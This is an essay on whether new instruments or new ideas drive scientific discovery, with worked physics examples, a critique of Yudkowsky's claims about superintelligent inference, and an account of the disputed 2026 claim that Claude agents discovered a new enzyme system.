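Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible lines gives 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, all correct. Niels Bohr derived it in 1913 from his model of the atom, and Lakatos thought that theorists would have deduced it even if Balmer had not found it. But Bohr recalled that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw the formula, which had been in print for 28 years, a few weeks before he finished his paper. His theory depended on the spectroscope that supplied the wavelengths. A better spectroscope would not have led him to it sooner, but a colleague who mentioned the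 formula to him in 1912 might have.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued that new laboratory techniques often come before theory and shape it. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this position. The electric battery is a good example. Alessandro Volta announced it in 1800, after stacking discs of two metals with wet cardboard between them. He wrongly believed that contact between the metals was enough to drive the current. Within weeks two Englishmen had used a battery to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and in 1807 Humphry Davy used one to isolate potassium and sodium. Chemists continued to disagree for decades about how the battery worked.

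In a talk excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven scientific revolutions driven by concepts in the last 500 years, against about twenty driven by tools. The seven were quantum mechanics, which he thought Kuhn had taken as his only model, and those associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud. In Dyson's terms, a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one finds new things that scientists then have to explain.

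Dyson named only two of his twenty tool-driven revolutions, Galileo's work with the telescope and the discovery of the double helix by X-ray diffraction. The double helix would fit almost as well among the idea-driven revolutions, because X-ray diffraction was forty years old by then and the structure explained something very old, how living things copy what they inherit. Many people would now also drop Freud from that group. The count mostly reflects how one well-read physicist sorted his examples.

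Dyson moved towards a middle position. In a passage quoted in Mein Naturwissenschaftsblog's *Kuhn and Galison* (2019), he wrote that "both pictures are true and neither is complete", and that Kuhn saw science as a theoretical physicist does, taking the data for granted. He thought Kuhn and Galison differed mainly in emphasis.

The balance may also differ between sciences. In 2012 Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist, replied to Dyson in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that tools matter more in chemistry and biology than in physics because the systems are too complicated for theory. He wrote that calculating how a simple molecule packs into a crystal is far harder than growing the crystal, even by trial and error. Computers have since become much better at this kind of prediction. If he is right about the reason, the advantage of tools over theory should shrink wherever calculation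 improves.

### What the counts measure

Krauss documents his examples much more thoroughly than Dyson does. His data cover 533 Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. He classes 149 of them (28%) as methods, which include instruments, and the other 384 as experimental or theoretical findings. He also lists ten methods that scientists used most often in later prize-winning work, among them the electron microscope, the laser and the centrifuge.

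Krauss's broadest claim is that every one of the 533 discoveries required a sophisticated method or instrument. He counts mathematics as a method, so a counterexample would have to be a modern discovery made without apparatus, statistics or mathematics, which is hard to imagine. The claim is therefore close to true by definition. His figure of 62% for discoveries that used statistical methods has a related weakness. Nearly every working scientist now has access to statistics, so that access can't explain why one of them made a discovery and another did not.

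Krauss's study of the origins of scientific fields has the same problem. Krauss reports that about a quarter of the roughly 350 fields are the new method itself, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, so in those cases the method was bound to come first.

Prizes also distort the count. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, geology or evolutionary biology, so a list of laureates leaves out most of the science that Darwin founded. The 228 other discoveries that Krauss adds help cover the years before 1901. But he classifies a prize-winning discovery by the papers that won the prize, and the committees have treated similar achievements differently. In 2013 the physics prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists for work they had published in 1964. In 2017 the prize for gravitational waves went to three physicists who had made the detector possible, because Einstein, who predicted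 the waves, was long dead. Both discoveries were predicted long before an enormous machine detected them, yet Krauss's rule classifies the Higgs as a theoretical discovery and gravitational waves as an observational one.

Even a perfect count of this kind would show only which tools were preconditions for discoveries, not what set the pace. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), one of Krauss's ten, illustrates the difference. PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Heating separates the two strands, short synthetic pieces of DNA attach at either end of the stretch, and an enzyme fills in the rest. Each round doubles the number of copies, so thirty rounds turn one molecule into 2³⁰, or about a billion. Kary Mullis, then at a biotechnology company, thought of PCR in 1983 and won a Nobel Prize for it.

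Biologists had known of suitable enzymes for PCR since the 1950s, and in 1971 Kjell Kleppe and colleagues described its principle of copying DNA repeatedly from both ends, but hardly anyone pursued it. Equipment caused some of the delay, since the short synthetic pieces of DNA were laborious to make until machines could make them around 1980. PCR then let biologists make discoveries they could not have made before, but it came late largely because few people had thought of it or seen its uses. A field can therefore lack a tool because it lacks the idea for one. Consistent with this, Krauss estimates that the first versions of six of his ten methods cost under $1,000 in today's money. This also suggests a role for AI, and a review in *Nature* of Krauss's 2026 book argues that AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools.

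Other researchers have counted papers instead of prizes. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, classified 3,117,335 papers from the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture, and found that the share mainly contributing a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to about 40% in 2019. The share rose at all five citation levels they sampled, from the most cited 1% to the least cited 1%. To classify the papers, they trained a computer program on 180,454 titles and abstracts from ten pairs of journals. One journal in each pair specialises in methods (*Journal of Neuroscience Methods*, for instance) and the other covers the same subject generally (*Journal of Neuroscience*). The program learned which words distinguish the two and classified 93.9% of test papers correctly.

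That accuracy measures how well the program identifies the kind of journal a paper came from, which is only a rough guide to whether the paper introduces a method. Several of the specialised journals are also recent, such as *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, which began in 2010. If the program mostly learned the vocabulary of methods papers from recent decades, it may miss older ones that use different terms.

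The timing of the rise raises a further doubt. Among the most cited papers, the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year until 1988, then by 3.42 points a year until 1991, or about ten points in three years. Krauss and colleagues credit cheap computers, new software and projects such as the sequencing of the human genome. But their main database, Web of Science, has routinely included abstracts only since about 1991. They report excluding the fewer than 3% of papers that lacked a title, abstract or year, which is hard to reconcile with that gap. If many of the earlier entries had little besides a title, the program had less text to analyze, and part of the jump may come from the database. They checked their results against a second database, but its coverage is good only from the mid-1990s, so it cannot settle what happened around 1990.

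The share of methods papers may well be growing, and Krauss and colleagues conclude that the availability of new methods sets the pace of progress. But the share would also grow if computers had made new methods easy to produce and publish, in which case methods would be getting less scarce. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how much sooner discoveries came because of the extra methods, which counting papers doesn't show.

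Zhang and colleagues come closer to a real comparison. They collected 310,086 papers based on work at 88 large facilities, such as particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources, and compared them with other papers by the same last authors, who usually lead the team. This removes one bias, since good scientists are more likely to get time on the machines. They called a paper novel if at least a tenth of the pairs of journals it cited were cited together less often than chance would predict.

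By this measure, 37.9% of the facility papers were novel, against 36.4% of the others. According to the paper's title, the facilities "yield" more novel knowledge. The difference is statistically solid, with 2.7 million papers compared, but it is only one and a half percentage points. Selection may explain part of it, because scientists compete for time at a facility and probably submit their most original projects. The gap was largest in the social sciences, at 43.7% against 30.1%, but that comparison includes only 26,000 papers and the uncertainty is wide.

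The small difference does not show that big machines matter little. Unusual combinations of citations are a poor measure of how surprising an observation is. Physicists could announce a new particle in a paper that cites only the usual particle physics journals, and Zhang and colleagues would class it as conventional. Most facility papers are routine anyway, and a machine may justify its cost through three or four results that barely affect an average over 300,000 papers.

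### Instruments that began as theory

Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, Magnetism and Machine Grease* cites crystallography and nuclear magnetic resonance as evidence that practical machines can start scientific revolutions. Krauss similarly writes that the most transformative tools generally arise from the practical shortcomings of earlier tools rather than from abstract theorising. Yet several of his ten examples depended heavily on theory. Von Laue's idea about waves and lattices led to X-ray diffraction, and Ruska's electron microscope relied on Hans Busch's 1926 calculation that a magnetic coil would focus electrons as a lens focuses light.

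The laser goes back to a calculation that Einstein published in 1917. He showed that light of the right frequency can make an atom that already holds extra energy release it as more light of the same frequency. Light passing through a gas therefore gains from atoms in the higher energy state and loses to atoms in the lower one. For the light to grow stronger, the higher state must hold more atoms than the lower, which never happens in a gas left to itself. There the ratio is

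N₂ / N₁ = e^(−hf / kT)

where N₂ and N₁ are the numbers in the higher and lower states, f is the frequency of the light, T is the temperature, and h and k are constants of nature. McKellar used the same law to take the temperature of cyanogen. For red light at room temperature the ratio is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, so practically every atom is in the lower state. For the microwaves that ammonia absorbs, at 24 billion cycles per second, it is 0.996.

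Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, worked with ammonia, which made the problem much easier because nearly half the molecules were already in the higher energy state. In 1954 he and his colleagues sent a beam of ammonia through an electric field that steered those molecules into a metal box and pushed the others aside. Microwaves built up inside the box. This device was the maser. In 1960 Theodore Maiman achieved the same with visible light, using a ruby and a flash lamp.

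Without Einstein's theory, nobody would have had much reason to sort molecules this way, but the theory was 37 years old by then. Townes also had microwave equipment and skills that engineers had developed for radar during the war. The visible version seems to have been delayed more by the lack of an idea. Rudolf Ladenburg in Berlin had measured an effect of Einstein's process in glowing neon by 1928, and the first gas laser, in 1960, used neon. Physicists in the 1930s had the theory, the gas and the electrical discharge, but nobody combined them with mirrors to send the light back and forth.

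Nuclear magnetic resonance also began with theory. In 1924 Pauli suggested that atomic nuclei spin, in order to explain tiny splittings in the light that atoms emit. A spinning nucleus acts as a small magnet, and in a magnetic field it absorbs radio waves at one particular frequency. For hydrogen this is

f = 42.6 × B

with f in megahertz and the field B in tesla. Isidor Rabi's group at Columbia had measured the factor 42.6 in the 1930s, using beams of molecules. In December 1945 Edward Purcell's team at Harvard placed paraffin wax in a field of about 0.7 tesla, set a radio circuit to 30 megahertz and adjusted the magnet until the wax absorbed. They were looking for a narrow signal that they would hardly have found by trying frequencies at random.

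The instrument then produced a result that the theory had not led anyone to expect. Around 1949 Warren Proctor and Fu Chun Yu, at Stanford, wanted to measure the magnetism of the nitrogen nucleus, and chose ammonium nitrate because it contains plenty of nitrogen. They expected one frequency and found two. The compound holds nitrogen in two chemical settings, where the surrounding electrons shield the nuclei by slightly different amounts. This was a nuisance for nuclear physicists, but it let chemists work out the structure of molecules from their frequencies.

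Scientists also need theory to read an instrument once they have built it. The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Galison quotes, held that theory dominates experimental work from the planning to the finishing touches. Galison's own field supplies a good test in the cloud chamber, a box of damp air in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. In a magnetic field the trail bends, and its radius r in metres gives the particle's momentum p:

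p = 0.3 × B × r

Here p is in GeV, following the convention in particle physics, and B is in tesla. The direction of the bend shows the sign of the charge, but only if one knows which way the particle was going. A negative electron travelling up leaves the same curve as a positive particle of the same mass travelling down. Until 1932 nobody had found a positive particle that light, so physicists who saw such tracks took them for electrons coming from the opposite direction.

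In August 1932 Carl Anderson, at the California Institute of Technology, photographed a particle passing through a lead plate in a cloud chamber. In a field of 1.5 tesla, its track had a radius of about 14 centimetres below the plate and 5 centimetres above it, which gives momenta of 0.063 and 0.023 GeV. Particles lose energy in lead, so this one must have been moving upwards, and the direction in which its track curved showed that its charge was positive. A proton with the momentum measured above the plate would have stopped after about five millimetres of air, but this particle travelled more than five centimetres. Anderson had found the positron, the positive counterpart of the electron. Paul Dirac had predicted it the year before, but Anderson was not looking for it.

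The positron supports Kuhn in that physicists had misread its tracks because of what they believed to exist. But the lead plate settled the matter without a new paradigm. To interpret the photograph, Anderson needed the law for how magnets bend moving charges, which was decades old and undisputed, while the theory in doubt was about which particles exist. Usually, as in this case, the theory needed to read an instrument is not the one being tested. Scientists who lack the theory needed to read their instruments can go badly wrong, as Riccioli did when he measured the discs of stars without a theory of diffraction.

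### Ideas that began as tools

A tool can also give a theorist an idea, even if it supplies no new data. Einstein worked in the Swiss patent office when he published special relativity in 1905, and Monoversum (2015) relates Galison's point that the office was an ideal place to see new technology, including schemes for synchronising electric clocks. Railways and telegraph companies needed distant clocks to agree, and a signal takes time to travel between them. Einstein's paper defines agreement in just this way. Send a flash of light from clock A at time t₁, let it reflect at clock B, and note its return to A at time t₂. The clocks agree if B showed

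t = (t₁ + t₂) / 2

when the flash arrived. Einstein then showed that people in relative motion who both follow this rule will disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. For clocks a distance L apart, the disagreement is about vL/c². A passenger on a train moving at 30 metres per second and somebody on the platform would disagree by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds over clocks 100 kilometres apart. No clock of 1905 could have shown this, so the clocks could have helped Einstein only as a way of thinking about time.

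The evidence that they helped is circumstantial. The patent office destroyed most of the opinions Einstein wrote there, and he credited his reading of the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach. According to Quotewise, Dyson read Galison as taking a middle position here as well, in which tools, ideas and philosophy merged at a critical moment.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argued in *From Tools to Theories* (1991) that psychologists turn their methods of analysing data into theories of how the mind works. Between about 1940 and 1955, American psychologists adopted statistical tests as their standard way to judge an experiment, and by 1955 more than 80% of the experimental articles in four leading journals used them. Psychologists later began to describe the mind itself as a statistician.

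One such theory concerns how people detect faint signals. Psychologists had long assumed that the ear has a threshold, below which a person hears nothing. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that a listener instead does something like a statistical test. Even in silence the nervous system is noisy, and a faint tone only raises the average level of activity. The listener says "yes" whenever the activity exceeds some chosen level, and so makes two kinds of error, missing real tones and reporting tones that were not there. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had analysed the same trade-off for scientific tests in the 1930s. The listener's ability to tell the tone from the noise is

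d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real tones reported, F is the share of silent trials on which the listener reports a tone, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A listener who reports 84% of the tones, with false alarms on 16% of silent trials, has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious listener who reports only 50% of the tones, with false alarms on 2.3% of silent trials, has a d′ of 0 − (−2) = 2. They hear equally well but differ in how readily they say yes, a distinction that the threshold theory could not express.

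In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that people work out causes much as a psychologist analyses an experiment. If Paul laughs at a comedian, we ask whether other people laugh too, whether Paul laughs at every comedian, and whether he laughs at this one every time. Kelley acknowledged that he had modelled this on the analysis of variance, a technique Ronald Fisher had developed for agricultural trials to separate the effects of several factors.

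Gigerenzer's best evidence is a comparison with Egon Brunswik, who in the 1940s had already described perception as a kind of intuitive statistics. Brunswik based his account on correlation, which experimental psychologists then regarded as second-rate, and few of them took up his idea. The idea of a statistical mind caught on only when it resembled the statistics most psychologists were using.

Still, the order of events does not prove that one caused the other. Tanner and Swets took much of their mathematics from engineers studying how well a radar receiver can pick an echo out of noise, so their theory might have appeared even if psychologists had never adopted significance tests. Radar is also a tool, but Gigerenzer's account depends on significance tests.

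Gigerenzer also thought that psychologists had carried the limits of their methods into their theories. An analysis of variance starts with data already in a table, and Kelley's theory likewise explains little about how people decide what to look for or when they stop looking.

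## How far reasoning can go on data already collected

Balmer's formula had been in print for 28 years before Bohr explained it. A superhuman thinker could probably work out more results like Bohr's from what scientists have already published, without a new instrument. Other questions would stay open however long it thought, because the published data fit more than one answer.

### How evidence changes belief

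An observation favours whichever theory made it more likely. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the observation if theory A is true, divided by its probability if theory B is true, and it changes the odds between them:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if A) / P(observation if B)

The phases of Venus give a simple example, using invented probabilities. Suppose that in 1610 an astronomer gives Ptolemy's system a 60% chance of being right and gives Copernicus's and Tycho's 20% each. Then Galileo reports that Venus sometimes looks small and round. Galileo must be mistaken if Ptolemy is right, so suppose the chance of such a report is 1% in that case and 95% if Copernicus or Tycho is right. Multiplying each system's starting probability by the chance of the report gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for Ptolemy and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for each of the others. Dividing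 by the total, so that the chances add up to 100%, leaves Ptolemy with 1.6% and the other two with 49.2% each.

The report of Venus's phases has nearly eliminated Ptolemy's system, which had been the favourite. It hasn't changed the odds between Copernicus and Tycho, because it has a probability of 0.95 under both systems, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Another thousand nights of watching Venus wouldn't change those odds either, so the choice between the two systems is underdetermined by these observations.

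Weak evidence accumulates unless the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. If each observation favours one theory by only 1.01 to 1, a thousand independent observations favour it by about 21,000 to 1. A patient thinker might therefore find a clear answer in a large archive where each record looks useless alone. The observations have to be independent, though. If Riccioli had measured a thousand stars instead of a few, he would have repeated the same error, because diffraction enlarged the apparent size of every star.

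Thinking can also help where the ratio is 1. The astronomers Hooke called "knowing and judicious" preferred Copernicus partly because his system was simpler, which is a judgement about the odds before any observation. A theorist may work out what a theory implies for data that nobody had compared it with, and find that the ratio there is far from 1. She may also think of a new theory, which matters because the formula only divides belief among theories already proposed.

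### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from a little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140 and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in what looks like a binary message. The signal stops after about 4.2 million bits, and the whole world spends ten years analysing it before the next instalment arrives. The instalments turn out to be pictures of another universe, and people work out much of its physics from the first few.

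Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the leading one. He accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people have achieved.

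The people in his story also lack the data to choose between theories. After ten years of work on the first picture, they still have two. One theory treats the picture as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out the leading versions of the grid theory. The third picture forces a major revision of the surviving theory, and later pictures add almost nothing.

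A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. He took it to mean that a superintelligence would consider Newton's law of gravity highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. He objected that too many other explanations fit. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, which would seem far-fetched to anyone who didn't know about the Earth.

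A second apple in the picture would not help. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. Even in a perfect vacuum, each apple would move only a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. (His figure is about ten times smaller because he forgot to divide by the apple's mass, but his argument still holds.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

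General relativity is much further out of reach. Its correction to Newton's law at the Earth's surface is roughly

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. Over a one-metre fall this comes to 0.7 nanometres. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, the correction is more than a million times smaller than a pixel. Averaging many measurements reduces the error only by the square root of their number, so closing the gap would take about two trillion independent measurements. Three frames from a one-megapixel camera contain about nine million brightness values, and most of them show the background.

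Even a perfect camera would not settle the matter, because the correction would look like slightly stronger gravity, and the viewer has no other way to know how strong gravity should be. The frames do not even show the weakening of gravity with height that Newton's law requires, because it changes the apple's position by only about 50 nanometres over a one-metre fall.

All of this counts against titotal's reading, which he admits is not the only possible one. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, and a mind can consider a theory it cannot confirm. By 1854 Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry that the theory uses, for reasons unrelated to gravity. Titotal's spaceship is also close to the idea that started Einstein toward general relativity in 1907, that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. So a falling apple can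 suggest the theory to someone with enough mathematics.

Yudkowsky's standard for an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme that gives every hypothesis a computer could run a starting weight, which halves for each extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down. Suppose that general relativity takes 200 bits more than "things fall with constant acceleration". Its starting weight is then 2⁻²⁰⁰ (about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹) times that of the simpler hypothesis. Three frames that fit both equally well don't change that ratio, and a vast number of other hypotheses of similar length have similar weights. Einstein could rank general relativity much higher because he already had special relativity, which rested on decades of work on electricity and light, and the frames contain nothing about either.

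The modest claim may therefore be true, but it is of little use to the superintelligence. Having general relativity on the list would mainly help it know which measurement to look for next. In Einstein's case, astronomers had already made a suitable one.

### Mercury

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun creeps forward a little on every lap. Most of this comes from the pull of the other planets. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, using records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun that went back to 1697, found 38 arcseconds per century that he could not explain. Later astronomers raised the figure to about 43. In November 1915 Einstein derived the extra angle per orbit from general relativity:

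Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

Einstein explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier reported it. A genius who read Le Verrier's paper in 1859 would have lacked much of what Einstein used, including James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light, which dates from the 1860s. Most of what Einstein used existed by the late 1880s, so a much better thinker could perhaps have explained the anomaly two or three decades sooner than he did.

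Other explanations also fitted Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier suspected an unseen planet inside it, because the same reasoning had worked before. In 1846 he had calculated from oddities in the motion of Uranus where another unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place on the first night he looked. Nobody ever found the one near Mercury. In 1894 Asaph Hall, an American astronomer, proposed that gravity falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published the same formula for Mercury as Einstein's, but he derived it from an argument about the speed of gravity that physicists later rejected.

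Likelihood ratios show why Einstein's success was stronger evidence than Hall's. When Einstein published, astronomers put the anomaly in Mercury's orbit at 45 ± 5 arcseconds. His theory had no adjustable number and had to give 43, whereas Hall could have chosen his exponent to match almost any value. If we suppose that Hall's theory could as easily have given any value between −100 and 100, its probability is spread over that whole range, and the likelihood ratio favors Einstein by about 15 to 1. Further reasoning on old data also counted against Hall, because his exponent disagreed with calculations of the Moon's orbit published in 1903.

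### Other records that waited for a reader

Galileo saw Neptune 234 years before Galle did. In December 1612 and January 1613, while following Jupiter's moons, he marked it in his notebook as a star. On 28 January he noted that it seemed to have moved relative to a neighbouring star since the previous night. He did not follow it up, and nobody noticed the entries until the astronomer Charles Kowal and the historian Stillman Drake went through the notebooks in 1980. Galileo's telescope was good enough to discover Neptune, but he had no reason to expect another planet.

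In 2007 the astronomer Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues reported a flash of radio waves lasting under five thousandths of a second, in data that the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded in 2001. Electrons in space slow low radio frequencies more than high ones, so a distant flash arrives spread out in time. In thousandths of a second, the delay is

Δt = 4.15 × DM × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the lowest and highest frequencies in billions of cycles per second, and DM, the dispersion measure, counts the electrons along the way. The burst had a DM of 375, which spread it over about a third of a second across the telescope's range. Our own galaxy could account for less than a tenth of those electrons, so the source had to be far outside it.

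This was the first fast radio burst, but the old data were not enough to convince everyone. In 2011 another team reported sixteen signals from Parkes that had a similar sweep but clearly came from the ground. Astronomers eventually traced them to people opening a microwave oven before it had finished. Some astronomers also doubted Lorimer's burst until a new survey found four more bursts in 2013.

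Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a discovery entirely by reading. In 1986 he noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less sticky. Another group reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two groups did not cite each other, and hardly anyone had read both. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

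A superhuman reader could look for such links throughout the scientific literature. Ten million papers make about 50 trillion pairs, and if only one pair in a billion suggested a treatment worth testing, there would be 50,000 trials to run. Swanson's idea took him some time in a library, but testing it required a trial with patients, a placebo and a cold room.

### Trading thought for tests

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a better mind would also need fewer tests. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, they concede that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but they list several ways to wait less. The simplest is to notice that old observations already contain the answer, as those of Mercury did. Another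 is to find a quicker test that is just as reliable.

They also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. Ten independent tests that each favour the right theory by 2 to 1 together favour it by about 1,000 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1). But if the tests share a fault, ten may provide little more evidence than one.

Running many tests at once and working out what the results mean afterwards can save even more. Suppose exactly one of 128 samples is contaminated. Testing them one by one may take 127 tests. A chemist could instead number the samples in binary, from 0000000 to 1111111, and make seven mixtures, one for each digit, each containing every sample with a 1 in that place. She can test all seven at once, and the results give the contaminated sample's number, with a 1 for each positive test and a 0 for each negative one. But each mixture contains 64 samples, which dilutes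 the contaminant 64-fold, so her instrument has to be sensitive enough to detect it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also propose building devices that experiment faster, such as a bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try. Such a device would be a new instrument, so the proposal shows that thinkers can improve their equipment, which nobody disputes. Their example of the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget, shows the same thing. They credit people who kept working on whatever was slowing the work down, but add that most of the mapping happened in the project's last two years, with better methods and equipment.

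Their last suggestion is to take the ten best guesses and build something that works whichever is right. They say early GPS satellites, for example, carried two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not. In fact, engineers gave a test satellite launched in 1977 one clock with a correction they could switch on from the ground. They ran it for about twenty days without the correction, saw that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and switched the correction on. The approach worked because there were only two possibilities to prepare for. It would not have prepared Kamerlingh Onnes for superconductivity, which nobody had predicted.

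Their main case study is the eclipse of 1919. General relativity predicts that starlight passing the Sun bends by an angle

δ = 4GM / (c²b)

where b is the distance at which the light passes the Sun's centre. At the Sun's edge this is 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's law gives if light falls as matter does. Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson organised expeditions to photograph the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory waited eight years for this test and that the wait blocked no real progress, since Mercury had already shown that it was right.

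The eight years must be counted from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of half the correct size. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. The Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich tried to test the 1911 prediction on old eclipse photographs, including some taken in the search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but the star images were not good enough. In 1914 he went to the Crimea to photograph an eclipse himself, and the Russians interned him when war broke out. Good photographs would have contradicted the 1911 prediction, but Einstein found the missing factor of two by calculation.

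Yudkowsky and Soares are right that theorists did not wait for the 1919 eclipse either. By 1917, Karl Schwarzschild had solved Einstein's equations for the space around a star, and Einstein had predicted gravitational waves and applied general relativity to the whole universe.

Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerate when they say general relativity was "clearly correct" before the eclipse. The theory also predicted that sunlight should be slightly redder than light from the same atoms on Earth, and in 1917 Charles St John, at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, reported that he could not find the effect. A fair-minded reader in 1918 had to weigh one striking success against one apparent failure. St John later changed his mind. The eclipse results were also less precise than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. One telescope in Brazil gave 1.98 arcseconds and the one on the island of Príncipe gave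 1.61. A second telescope in Brazil gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers discounted it because the Sun's heat seemed to have spoiled its focus.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fast-thinking civilisation could have tested the theory sooner by observing black holes or, if it had spaceflight, by putting clocks on satellites. Both tests are quick only for a civilisation that already has the instruments. Astronomers identified the first black hole in the early 1970s, with the help of X-ray detectors carried above the atmosphere by rockets and satellites. A GPS clock gains about 38 millionths of a second a day, and the best clocks of 1915 varied by far more than that, about a hundredth of a second a day.

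### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biologists have collected far more DNA sequences than they can read closely. Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026) that agents running on its AI model Claude had made a discovery in such data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters.

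About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, a total of more than two years of work. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and picked about twenty for closer study. An agent noticed a stretch of DNA about 200 letters long that repeated many times beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR. Anthropic named the system ART.

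The first check also used old data. In 2022, other researchers published a record of the RNA that bacteria produce while one of these viruses infects them, but they did not study the repeats. Anthropic found that the repeats produced large amounts of small RNA molecules.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had analysed the same 2022 record a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had not published his findings, but he had used Claude for about three years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system.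 He worries that Anthropic trained later models on what he had shared. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them.

The overlap is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Anyone who looks for these enzymes in the public databases searches the same viruses, and anyone who wants to know whether the repeats make RNA will look for a published record of such an infection. If few such records exist, two independent groups could easily choose the same one. Many biologists use Claude, so whatever the agents found, there was a fair chance that one of its users had been working on it. But Mestre says the systems are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, which makes a quick independent find less likely. He acknowledges that he cannot be sure.

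Yoon and colleagues say the agents' transcripts show that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. That doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts might do the same. Anthropic could provide better evidence by letting outsiders inspect its training data, or by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the repeats. A mistake or arbitrary choice from his drafts that also appeared in the agents' reports would suggest copying.

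It is also unclear how new the finding was. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein beside them. Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", in a report republished by The Irish Times.

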